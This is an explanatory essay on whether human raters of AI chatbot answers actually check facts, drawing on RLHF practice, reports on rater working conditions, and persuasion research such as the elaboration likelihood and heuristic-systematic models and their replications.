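# How much effort human raters spend checking AI answers: cognitive-miser and dual-process accounts

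## What raters do, and why their effort is in question

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the chatbots' answers. A rater reads a question and one or more answers, then gives a score or picks the better answer. Companies use some of these judgments to measure how good a model is, and others to train the next version to produce more of what raters approved. In both cases the company wants to know which answer is better, but it learns only which one a rater with limited time and knowledge judged to be better. How often that judgment is wrong depends partly on whether the rater looked anything up.

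Psychologists have studied for decades when people think hard about a claim and when they settle for a quick impression. Some describe people as cognitive misers, who use as little mental effort as a task allows. Dual-process theories describe a quick and an effortful way of reaching a judgment, and explain when people use each. Psychologists developed these ideas long before anyone rated a chatbot, so how well they apply to raters is an open question.

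### From a rating to a trained model

The usual method of training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which questions whether ratings measure real preferences, describes the standard procedure in three stages. Raters compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score as high as possible with the reward model.

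Raters compare two answers on a simple scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which leaves no room for a tie. Before training, developers commonly discard most of this detail and keep only which answer won. The winner only has to be better than the other answer, and sometimes both are wrong.

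The reward model gives each answer a number. Developers commonly connect these numbers to the raters' choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{a rater prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With equal scores, the predicted chance is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is about 73%, and if A leads by two, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. The formula does not include how a rater reached a choice, so for the same pair of answers, a choice made after an hour with the sources changes the scores by the same amount as one made in ten seconds.

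### Where people still rate in 2026

Human raters are no longer the only source of feedback. In mathematics, a program can compare an answer with the known solution and label it right or wrong. Programs can also check whether an answer follows certain instructions, such as starting every sentence with a given letter. Developers also have AI models compare answers instead of people, and many new teams do this because human data is expensive. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000, delivered over about six weeks, as a small one. The exact mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown outside the companies, which limits what outsiders can say about how much raters contributed to a given model.

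Many people still rate AI answers. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of generated answers. Under one instruction guide, answers should give "helpful and accurate assistance" in a style that is clear, natural and suitably warm. Reading an answer is enough to judge its warmth, but often not its accuracy.

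Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review as well. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5, it states that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour from the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training section of the company's November system card and earlier ones, so the practice has probably not changed since. Schwartz (2026) mentions in passing, in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, that Google has thousands of quality raters who help test and improve its search and AI results.

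Ordinary users also rate answers, by clicking thumbs up or down or by choosing between two answers that a chatbot shows side by side. On Arena, a public site, visitors compare answers from different models and can declare a tie. Some companies train on these choices, while others only use them to compare models. Unpaid users work under very different conditions from contractors with written instructions, so evidence about one group may not apply to the other.

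### Reading an answer and checking it

Suppose a user asks what an appeals court decided in a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. The rater sees two fluent answers of about equal length. Both correctly report that the tenant won, and both explain why. According to Answer A, the court also ordered the landlord to pay for the tenant's repairs, but according to Answer B, it sent the question of repair costs back to the trial judge. The ruling is 20 pages long, and only a passage near the end shows that Answer B is right.

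A rater can read this pair in two minutes and judge whether each answer addresses the question, whether it contradicts itself, and whether a layperson could follow it. But the rater can't tell the true detail from the false one without a check, which means testing an answer against something outside it, such as a source, a calculation or a program run. Here the rater would have to find the ruling and read it, which might take most of an hour, or ten minutes for someone who knows where to look and how rulings are laid out.

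Checking an answer is different from reading it more carefully. A rater might spend a quarter of an hour pondering which outcome is more usual in tenancy cases. That would take real mental effort and might improve the odds of picking the right answer, but the rater would still be guessing how this court ruled. A housing lawyer who remembers the case could pick Answer B at once, with no check and hardly any effort. So a study that measures only time spent, thought or checking has not measured the other two.

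The example also challenges a common argument for collecting preferences. Lambert reports the intuition that, for both people and AI models, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That is plausible for anything a reader can see on the page. In the court case, most of this advantage disappears because the rater needs the same 20 pages as someone writing a correct answer. An AI grader that receives only the two answers has the same problem, unless it learned about the ruling in training. If the rater picks Answer A, the result is a false positive, a wrong answer that a rater has approved, and the reward model is trained on it as another example of what people prefer.

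### Reasons to doubt that raters check

The raters described in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who rate in their off-hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them should be able to read a court ruling, but it is less clear whether their working conditions allow it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, lists low wages, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among those conditions.

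Some raters avoid effort by having AI do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, each of which can include more than ten thousand contractors. Two of them said that people had lost the work for using AI to do it. One contractor admitted to using AI, explaining that they needed "a little boost" in a job that brought no joy. Contractors who review other people's work look for signs of AI use, such as finishing very quickly. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it forbids the practice and removes anyone it catches.

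A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described paying no attention to the answers and choosing at random, or deliberately choosing the worst one. Only the random choices look like saving effort, since deliberately picking the worst answer is sabotage that requires reading the answers. These few accounts show that careless rating happens, but not how common it is.

Broader evidence suggests that some ratings carry little information. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two datasets of human feedback for inconsistency. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They connect this to an old finding that people often answer opinion survey questions on which they have no real opinion. They also note that time pressure encourages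 snap judgments.

This effect is large, but it bears only indirectly on checking. Harmfulness is partly a matter of values, so there is often no document that would settle it, and a rater may waver even after a lot of thought. Consistency doesn't prove effort either, since someone who always prefers the longer answer will look perfectly reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those where one answer is clearly better, probably do reflect stable preferences. In the court case, by contrast, the rater may have a perfectly stable preference for the answer that gets the ruling right but not know which one that is.

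### The effort-saving mind

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, argued that people lack the time, information and mental capacity to find the best option, so they satisfice, which means they stop at an option that seems good enough. A rater satisfices by reading Answer A, finding it sensible, skimming Answer B and seeing no reason to switch. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied Simon's idea to survey respondents, whose task is fairly similar to rating.

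Social psychologists came to a similar view by a different route. In 1958 Fritz Heider had pictured ordinary people as naive scientists who observe others and reason about the causes of their behavior. But in later experiments, Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and others kept finding that people relied on mental shortcuts. William McGuire, who studied persuasion, wrote of the "lazy organism" in 1969. Shelley Taylor called people "cognitive misers" in 1981, and her 1984 book with Susan Fiske, *Social Cognition*, made the phrase well known. Fiske and Taylor did not mean it purely as an insult, since people face far more information than they can process and a shortcut that usually works is often the sensible choice.

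The cognitive miser is an incomplete theory of rating because it doesn't explain well when people put in more effort. Most people think harder about buying a car than about buying toothpaste. By the 1990s Fiske, Taylor and others preferred to speak of the "motivated tactician", who takes shortcuts when little is at stake and makes an effort when it matters. An employer could do little about simple misers except make checks almost effortless, but if raters are tacticians, it can also change how much a correct judgment matters to them.

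Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) draws a related distinction between System 1, which is quick, automatic thinking, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. A fluent answer immediately seems right (System 1), and unless the reader senses a problem, they accept that impression with little further thought (System 2). This describes careless rating well enough. The labels are less useful for distinguishing raters who check from those who don't, because a rater can think slowly without looking beyond the two answers. A rater who spends fifteen minutes thinking about what courts usually do in tenancy cases is using System 2 throughout, even if they look nothing up.

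Research on persuasion offers a more specific prediction. Two theories from the 1980s, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, hold that people scrutinise a message when they have both the motivation and the ability to do so. Otherwise they lean on easily noticed cues, such as length, a confident tone or the presence of a citation. Applied to rating, this means that raters check an answer when they want their judgment to be right and have the knowledge, time, tools and access to check it. If this is right, a bonus for accuracy won't lead a rater to check a ruling they can't get hold of, nor will a link to the ruling be enough if they don't care which answer wins.

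So far this is an inference. The theories rest mainly on experiments in which students read or heard a persuasive message and then gave their opinion of it. The students had no quota or supervisor, and they generally had no chance to look anything up. The researchers tried to measure how carefully the students thought about the arguments. A rater could weigh every sentence of both answers with that kind of care and still pick Answer A.

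## The elaboration likelihood model: weighing arguments or following cues

By the late 1970s, research on persuasion had produced conflicting findings. An expert speaker made a message more convincing in some experiments, made no difference in others, and in a few made it less convincing. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo suggested that people can reach an opinion in two ways. On the central route, they weigh the arguments in a message. On the peripheral route, they go by a cue, such as the speaker's reputation, without examining the arguments. An impressive name should therefore sway people on the peripheral route much more than people on the central route.

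Petty and Cacioppo designed the elaboration likelihood model to predict how likely a person is to engage in elaboration, their word for careful thought about the arguments. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), they drew the model as a flow chart and condensed it into seven postulates.

### Motivation, ability and what follows

The chart starts with someone who has just heard or read a persuasive message. The first question is whether this person wants to think about it. People are more willing when the subject affects them, when they feel responsible for the judgment, or when they enjoy thinking. A willing person must also be able to think about the message. Distraction, confusing wording or a lack of background knowledge can prevent that, while hearing the message again can help.

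When a person is willing and able to weigh a message's arguments, their opinion moves towards the message if the arguments provoke mostly favourable thoughts, and away from it if the thoughts are mostly unfavourable. The new opinion tends to last if the person remembers those thoughts.

When people are unwilling or unable to weigh the arguments, or when their thoughts are neither mostly favorable nor mostly unfavorable, they rely on cues. An attractive or expert speaker, or a long list of unexamined arguments, can then temporarily shift their opinion. Without such a cue, they keep their old opinion or drift back to it.

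Raters don't have that last option, because they usually have no opinion about which of two answers is better before reading them, and the task requires a choice, or a tie if the scale allows one. An indifferent rater may therefore depend on cues more than an indifferent listener does, though this is an inference from the model, and the persuasion experiments did not test it.

The two routes are the ends of a continuum. Petty and Cacioppo imagine people hearing the US Treasury Secretary propose a tax reform. One person goes to the library, consults tax lawyers, and works out their own taxes under the new rules. Another supports the reform because they trust the Secretary. Most people fall somewhere in between, and may weigh a couple of the arguments but rely on the Secretary's reputation for the rest.

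Mental effort alone doesn't put someone on the central route. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and relates each option to what they know about the subject. The other hasn't studied and reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer, or that "c" has already come up twice. The unprepared student may read every option and think hard, but about exams in general rather than the question. A rater who puzzles over which answer a supervisor would probably prefer is doing much the same thing.

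### The seven postulates

In plain words, the postulates are:

1. People want their opinions to be correct.
2. How much thought they will or can give a message depends on the person and the situation.
3. Any feature of the situation can change an opinion by acting as an argument, by acting as a cue, or by affecting how much people think and in which direction.
4. Some influences make people better or worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, without favouring either side.
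5. Other influences tilt people's thoughts towards one side.
6. The less people weigh the arguments, the more cues matter, and the reverse.
7. Opinions that come from weighing arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and withstand counterarguments better than opinions that come from cues.

Petty and Cacioppo use an imaginary cigarette advertisement to show how one feature can play several roles. The advertisement shows a couple riding through mountains, with a list of 20 reasons to buy the brand below the picture. For smokers over fifty who worry about their health, the reasons may work as arguments if they deal with matters such as tar. Teenage smokers may care more about looking rugged, so the picture itself is relevant information for them. A teenager who doesn't smoke might be briefly impressed just because the list is long.

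A citation in an AI answer could work in the same three ways. A rater who knows the cited work may treat it as evidence. Another may simply think the citation looks scholarly, and a third may find it odd and start reading more critically. So we could not tell how carefully raters read answers just from knowing that they prefer those with citations.

Thinking harder can also mean thinking in a biased way. More thought should help a couple comparing mortgages find the better loan, because they have no stake in which bank turns out best. But parents wondering whether their children are delinquents would much rather reach one conclusion than the other. Political beliefs may have a similar effect. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reported on three experiments in which people's existing beliefs affected their judgments of political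 arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. On such subjects, encouraging raters to think more might only give them more reasons for the side they already favour.

The claim that considered opinions last longer matters less for AI ratings, because companies record each rating immediately. A preference the rater would have forgotten by the next day counts as much as a firm one. Asking raters to judge the same pair of answers again would reveal some of these passing preferences, but not a consistent habit of choosing the longer answer.

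### An exam next year or in ten years

The best-known test of the model varied motivation, arguments and a cue in a single experiment. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, recruited 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students believed they were rating the sound quality of recordings for a campus radio station. Each heard the same man argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

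To vary motivation, the researchers told half the students that the university might make such changes the following year, and the other half that any changes would take effect in ten years. Only the first group would have to take the exam. To vary the cue, they told half the students that the recording was based on a report by a high-school class, and the other half that it was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor.

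Both versions of the message contained eight arguments and were the same length. The strong version relied on data, such as falling test scores that had begun to rise at universities that brought in the exam. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about the author's friend, who had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The experimenters kept the number of arguments the same because an earlier experiment by the psychologist Shelly Chaiken had varied it, and listeners can use the number as a cue without weighing the arguments themselves.

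Afterwards the students gave their opinion of the exam. The researchers standardised the answers so that zero is about average and one point is roughly a standard deviation. A separate group of 18 students, who heard no message, averaged −0.18.

| When the exam would start | Strong arguments, commission | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, commission | Weak arguments, school class |
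|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

On average across these groups, strong arguments produced about 1.1 points more support than weak ones when the exam was a year away, but only 0.3 points more when it was ten years away. The Carnegie name showed the opposite pattern, raising support by about 0.1 points among students who might have to take the exam and 0.7 points among those who wouldn't.

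A result like this is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The interaction between personal involvement and argument quality was reasonably clear (F(1, 137) = 6.05, p < .02). The interaction between involvement and expertise only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (F(1, 137) = 3.92, p < .05) and would be weak evidence on its own.

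The students also listed the arguments they could remember. Those with little at stake recalled about as many as those facing the exam, and students who remembered more were no more likely to agree. The students with little at stake had evidently heard and understood the message, but its quality had little effect on them. Similarly, if supervisors ask raters to summarise the answers, a good summary shows that a rater read an answer, but the rater may still have relied on a cue to choose.

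In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with magazine advertisements. The arguments for a product mattered more to students with a reason to care about it, while students without one responded more to whether the endorsers were sports celebrities or ordinary citizens.

Like the ten-year group, a rater judging an answer about a stranger's tenancy dispute won't be affected by the outcome. But the rater may have a job to keep, an incentive the students lacked, so we can't tell from the experiment how motivated a typical rater is.

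### Distraction

The exam study varied how much students wanted to think, whereas two earlier experiments, published in 1976 by Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock, interfered with students' ability to think. Students listened to a message while recording where on a screen an X flashed. The more often it flashed, the less attention they could spare for the message.

Psychologists at the time had two explanations for how distraction affects persuasion. According to effort justification, people who struggle to follow a message convince themselves that it was worth the trouble, so distraction should make any message more persuasive. According to thought disruption, distraction prevents the thoughts a message would have provoked. It should therefore make weak arguments more persuasive, since they mostly provoke objections, and strong arguments less persuasive, since they mostly provoke agreement.

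The results fit the thought-disruption explanation. Distraction raised agreement with a message that was easy to argue against and lowered agreement with one that was hard to argue against. So distraction had made the students less sensitive to the difference between good and bad arguments, rather than more gullible in general.

If hurried or tired raters react similarly, they will score bad answers too high and good ones too low. Their average score might hardly change, and a company watching only that average would miss the problem. Unlike the students, who could not replay the recording they heard, raters can reread a written answer if their quota leaves them time.

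### People who enjoy thinking

Some people seek out mental effort even when nothing is at stake. Cacioppo and Petty called this trait need for cognition and measured it with a questionnaire about how much a person enjoys complex, deliberate thought. The questionnaire measures inclination rather than intelligence. If the model is right, people who score high should respond more to the quality of arguments than people who score low.

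Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris tested this in 1983. They gave students who had scored in the top or bottom third on the questionnaire either strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams. Both groups preferred the strong arguments, but the gap was wider among students who liked to think (F(1, 110) = 22.45, p < .001). This interaction accounted for about 17% of the variation left unexplained by the study's other factors, a large effect by the field's standards.

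Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten psychological studies at many sites, did not find the effect. Its 2,365 participants again rated the strong arguments above the weak ones, but their need for cognition made no detectable difference to the gap (F(1, 2361) = 0.13, p = .72). FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed".

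The replication differed from the original in ways that could have affected the result. To save time, the project measured need for cognition with six questions instead of the full questionnaire's 34, and the short version was less reliable. Participants also saw much less difference between the strong and weak arguments, with an effect of about 3% on the measure that gave 59% in 1983. If the two sets of arguments seem nearly alike, even people with a high need for cognition will have little difference to notice.

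The Many Labs researchers had considered both points. They thought a less reliable questionnaire would shrink the effect but was unlikely to erase it in a sample of that size. Sites where the arguments differed more clearly did not show a larger effect of need for cognition, and if anything showed a smaller one.

Petty and Cacioppo published a reply in 2016, and in 2017 Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested some of its points by comparing the Many Labs procedure with a revised one. They found the original effect only with the revised procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues then repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017). They too found the effect with the revised procedure (p < .001), but it was much smaller than Luttrell's team had estimated. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the Many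 Labs procedure (p = .135), though they still recommend it, with large samples.

A rough conversion shows how far the estimate has fallen. Ebersole and colleagues report an effect of f² = 0.025, where f² compares the variation that an effect explains with the variation that remains unexplained. On the same scale, the 1983 result is

$$f^2 = \frac{0.17}{1 - 0.17} \approx 0.20$$

or about eight times as large. Part of the gap may come from the original design, since comparing only the top and bottom thirds of a group exaggerates differences. The effect is probably real but small. A company that screened raters with this questionnaire should not expect much from it, even if the results carry over from students reading about exams.

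### A theory that can explain too much

Need for cognition is only one way of varying how much people think, and a broader review found more support for the model. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter, which pooled 134 effects, broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. A pooled result is more trustworthy than any single experiment, although journals' preference for positive findings can inflate it.

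Simply Psychology also reports the criticism that the model is too flexible to refute. This has some force, because a researcher who can decide what role an expert's name played after seeing the result can explain almost any result. If the name makes a message more persuasive, the researcher can say it acted as a cue, and if it makes the message less persuasive, that it led people to think harder about weak arguments. Simply Psychology also mentions a rival theory, the unimodel, which treats the two routes as one process.

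Flexibility is useful when it leads to a prediction that could fail. Petty and colleagues describe an experiment in which rhetorical questions made uninvolved listeners think more about a message but disrupted the thinking of involved ones, which a simpler theory would have struggled to explain. Other predictions have held up less well. Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala proposed that people become more involved when a speaker's confidence doesn't match their expertise, as when an expert is hesitant or an amateur is very sure. FORRT's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* records a failed 2024 replication, in which sounding certain helped experts a little and any benefit for non-experts was too small to distinguish from zero.

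The reliance on students is another limit. *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics in the U.S. adult population* (2019) reports tests of seven well-known findings about social influence and mental shortcuts in representative samples of American adults. Six held up, but the effects were weaker on average than in past studies of students, and strongest among adults who resembled students. The effects that the model predicts might also be weaker among raters.

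### What makes an argument strong

Petty and Cacioppo used students' reactions, rather than a judgment of logic or evidence, to decide which arguments were "strong". In a pretest, they asked students to think about a pool of arguments and write down their thoughts. They called an argument strong if it drew mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it drew mostly objections.

The persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe objected in 1990 that defining strong arguments as those that persuade people who think about them makes the main prediction circular. Finding that thoughtful people prefer strong arguments is then like reporting that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried". A researcher who failed to get the effect could always blame the choice of arguments.

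The objection is right about what "strong" means, but the experiments still found things that the definition doesn't guarantee. Students weighed the arguments more when the exam was planned for next year than when it was ten years away, and an expert's name influenced them less. However, the experiments can't show that people who weigh arguments reach the truth.

The original strong and weak arguments differed in logic as well as appeal. In *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), two judges assessed 18 of them using a checklist, with questions such as whether something else could have caused the claimed benefit. About 90% of the answers for the strong arguments were favourable and 3% unfavourable, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones.

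But the appeal of the promised benefits, rather than logic, may have persuaded the students. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguished how likely a promised benefit is from how desirable it is, and concluded that earlier experiments had mixed the two. Their own participants noticed that the strong arguments promised more desirable things, such as higher salaries, but not that these arguments also supported their promises better.

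The 2002 paper then describes an experiment with two versions of a text that differed only in the support for their claims. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read about a proposed oral exam, planned either for their own university the next year or for another university in about ten years. Both versions said the exam would lead to higher grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries, but the support in the weak version had deliberate flaws. The university where grades had risen had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials, which might have been the real cause. A teacher vouched for the improvement in teachers, and the evidence on salaries came from one hotel and catering school.

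The flaws made no detectable difference to students' opinions, even when the exam was coming to their own university. With only 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The students' written thoughts are more telling, because only two of the 302 they listed concerned the planted flaws. Some students may have spotted a flaw without writing it down, but the researchers had tested the material in advance and considered the flaws easy to see.

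A rater faces the same kind of difficulty when an answer recommends a treatment or a business plan. The rater can easily see that the promised result would be good, but has to read more critically to notice that the evidence doesn't support the promise. Personal involvement did not make the Nijmegen students read more critically.

### Weighing an answer and checking it

One of Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments is that a five-year study at Duke University found that undergraduates' average grades rose by 31% after the university introduced comprehensive exams, compared with 8% at similar universities without them. A student who weighed this carefully could reasonably find it persuasive. The comparison answers the objection that grades might have been rising everywhere.

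The experiments did not depend on whether the evidence in the arguments was true. Petty and Cacioppo write that researchers can construct strong arguments "even if that requires fabricating information". A student who thought hard about an invented statistic would be more impressed by it than one who barely listened. To discover that it was invented, the student would have had to look for the study or ask Duke.

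Careful thought can still catch some false answers. It can reveal that two paragraphs contradict each other or that a conclusion doesn't follow. Elaboration also includes relating a message to what one already knows, so it can expose a claim that conflicts with the reader's knowledge, as it would for the housing lawyer who remembers the tenancy ruling. A rater who doesn't know the case would see nothing wrong with Answer A, since a court might well order a landlord to pay for repairs.

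More thought could even make such a rater more confident in the wrong answer. If Answer A gave a sensible legal reason for the invented order, a careful rater would notice the reason and count it in the answer's favour, while a careless one might miss it. The persuasion experiments make this plausible but did not measure it, since their participants gave opinions on a policy and had no factual error to find.

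Petty and Cacioppo expected highly motivated people to look for relevant information outside the message as well as in memory, and their most diligent taxpayer goes to the library. But the students in the exam study sat in cubicles with headphones on, so the researchers could not see who would have looked for outside information. To test whether raters would, researchers would have to give them access to the court's ruling, vary how much a correct choice matters to them, and count how many open it.

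## The heuristic-systematic model: thinking until one is confident enough

Shelly Chaiken developed the heuristic-systematic model independently of Petty and Cacioppo, at about the same time as they developed theirs. Like them, she distinguished a quick way of judging a message from an effortful one. Her model also describes when people stop thinking, which matters for rating because every rater has to decide when to stop checking an answer.

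The idea owes something to Shelley Taylor, who later called people cognitive misers. Chaiken and Ledgerwood, in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, recall that Chaiken came across Taylor's dissertation in 1975. Taylor had shown women pictures of three men and given some of the women false readings of their own bodily reactions, which suggested a strong preference for one man. Women who did not expect to meet any of the men relied on the readings when rating each man's attractiveness. The readings had no effect on women who expected to meet one of the men in a few weeks. These women spent longer looking at the pictures and seemed to make more critical comments. Chaiken suspected that people treat persuasive messages the same way.

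### The confidence gap

Systematic processing means trying to understand all the available information by thinking about it carefully. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule to something easy to notice. Chaiken and Ledgerwood's examples include "experts know best", "consensus implies correctness" and "argument length equals argument strength". People learn these rules from experience and may apply them deliberately or without noticing.

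A rule affects a judgment only if it comes to mind and the person considers it reliable for that question. A voter might trust Greenpeace's endorsement of an environmental measure but not the National Basketball Association's, even if they like both organisations equally. Similarly, a rater who has seen many invented citations may stop treating a citation as a sign of accuracy.

Two principles determine how much a person thinks. According to the least effort principle, people prefer the quick way when nothing else is at stake. According to the sufficiency principle, they sometimes want more confidence than the quick way gives them, and will work to get it. The sufficiency threshold is the degree of confidence a person wants before settling on a judgment, and the confidence gap is how far short of it they are:

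$$\text{confidence gap} = \text{desired confidence} - \text{actual confidence}$$

People try simple rules first and stop if the rules make them confident enough. Otherwise, they think systematically until they reach that level of confidence, provided they are able to.

Some invented percentages show how the theory would apply to the court ruling, though the theory itself does not express confidence this way. Suppose Answer A, which wrongly reports that the court ordered the landlord to pay for repairs, reads fluently and cites the case. On that basis alone, a rater feels 85% sure that it is the better answer. If the rater wants to be 80% sure, there is no gap, so they pick Answer A without checking further. A rater who wants to be 95% sure is ten points short and keeps checking.

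A rater can keep thinking without checking anything. If rereading both answers makes the second rater 95% sure of Answer A, they stop there. The threshold is for how sure the rater feels, which can be very different from how likely they are to be right. If they are still below the threshold after more thinking, then under the model they have a reason to open the ruling. If they can't access it, they have to submit a choice while less sure than they want to be.

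The gap between the confidence a person wants and what they have can widen because they want more or have less. An employer might therefore get raters to think more without making them care more about the result. If the first rater learned that many fluent, cited answers contain errors, their confidence might drop from 85% to 65%, below the 80% they want. Conversely, as chatbots write more polished answers, raters may feel more confident after a first impression and so think less if their standards stay the same. Both predictions follow from the model, but the persuasion experiments did not test them on raters.

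Systematic processing can include looking things up. Chaiken and Ledgerwood give the example of someone who reads as many newspaper and magazine reports as possible about an economic policy. Most of the experiments gave people only a message, but Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe one exception, a mock presidential election that Richard Lau and David Redlawsk ran in 2001. Participants chose from a list of topics on a computer, and the researchers recorded which topics they opened. Over 90% of participants opened items from each of five categories that can serve as shortcuts, such as endorsements and polls. Participants relied on shortcuts more when the list scrolled past than when it stayed still.

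People sometimes look things up to find a cue. A rater might open a citation, see that it leads to a respected law journal, and close it without reading the relevant passage. Counting how many raters open a source would then overstate how many check the answer against it.

### The likeable administrator

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, reported the first experiments designed to test the model. In Experiment 1, students at the University of Massachusetts expected to discuss an assigned topic at a second session. They then read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch from two semesters to three terms. Some students read about the topic they expected to discuss, so they had more reason to form a sound opinion. The others read about the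 other topic.

Chaiken varied a cue by having the administrator describe undergraduates as either responsible and mature or irresponsible and immature. She varied the content by giving him either six arguments or two. The table shows how far each group's average opinion moved towards his position on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had not read about that topic. It covers the 183 students whose data she analysed.

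| Topic the student expected to discuss | Likeable, six arguments | Likeable, two arguments | Unlikeable, six arguments | Unlikeable, two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the interview | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| A different one | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Among students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments produced about 1.7 points more change than two, and a likeable administrator produced 0.6 points more than an unlikeable one. Among the other students, the difference was 0.8 points for the number of arguments and 1.4 points for likeability. In each group, only the larger effect was statistically significant.

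The opinion results from this experiment are weak evidence for the model. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the groups differ. When Chaiken tested the differences directly, neither was significant (p = .24 for arguments and p = .25 for likeability).

Her other measures are more convincing. The experimenter secretly timed the students, and those who expected to discuss the topic spent longer reading (p < .005). They also remembered more arguments, an average of 2.40 compared with 1.98. About ten days later, a caller asked all the students for their opinions in what seemed to be an unrelated campus survey. The students who had expected to discuss the topic had largely kept their new opinions. Among the students who had not expected a discussion, the opinion change that the likeable administrator produced had shrunk from 2.59 points to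 1.65.

Experiment 2 set the cue against the content. Eighty University of Toronto students read either one argument from a likeable speaker or five from an unlikeable one, for a change that would take effect in 1981 or 1985. With the later date, the likeable speaker was clearly more persuasive (4.68 points against 2.18). With the earlier date, the five arguments were slightly more persuasive (3.73 against 2.78), but not significantly. This time the direct test of the difference between the groups was significant (F(1, 76) = 4.30, p < .05).

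Neither experiment shows which rule the students used. "Argument length equals argument strength" is on the list of rules, so the students who responded to six arguments may have been counting them. Students also considered the likeable administrator more expert and more sincere, so they may have been following "experts know best" rather than agreeing with someone they liked. A warm AI answer might similarly seem better informed, although Chaiken's students believed they were reading a person's words.

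### When the cue meets the evidence

People who think systematically have usually noticed the cues as well. The model describes three ways in which the two can combine:

- **Attenuation:** careful thought turns up something that contradicts the cue, and overrides it. A rater impressed by Answer A's citation reads the ruling, sees that the judge sent the repair costs back, and picks Answer B.
- **Additivity:** the cue and the evidence agree, and both count. If Answer B had the citation, a rater who read the ruling would be surer of it than the ruling alone would make them.
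- **Bias:** the cue creates an expectation that colours how the person interprets the evidence. A rater who trusts the citation reads an unclear passage in the ruling as support for Answer A.

In 1991, Durairaj Maheswaran and Chaiken varied how important a task seemed and whether a message's content matched what a cue had led people to expect. People who saw the task as important thought systematically either way. Those who saw it as unimportant did so only when the message and the cue clashed, and otherwise relied mainly on the cue. The sufficiency principle explains this, since a contradiction lowers people's confidence below the level they want, even when they don't want to be especially sure.

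Surprise doesn't always make people think more. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) point to evidence that people examine a message less when its source takes an unexpected position. People may assume, for example, that an oil company would support a carbon tax only if the case for it were strong. Such a surprise could raise confidence instead of lowering it.

Chaiken and Maheswaran then studied motivated readers who were given unclear evidence, in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). Participants read a description of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100. To make the task important, the researchers told some participants that they belonged to a small group whose opinions would carry a lot of weight, and that shops in their area would sell the machine. They told the others that they belonged to a large group in which individual opinions mattered little,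 and that the machine would be sold elsewhere.

The description supposedly came from *Consumer Reports*, a respected magazine that tests products, or from a promotional pamphlet by the retailer Kmart. It contained strong arguments, weak arguments, or an ambiguous mix of the two. Participants then gave their opinion of the machine and listed the thoughts they had while reading.

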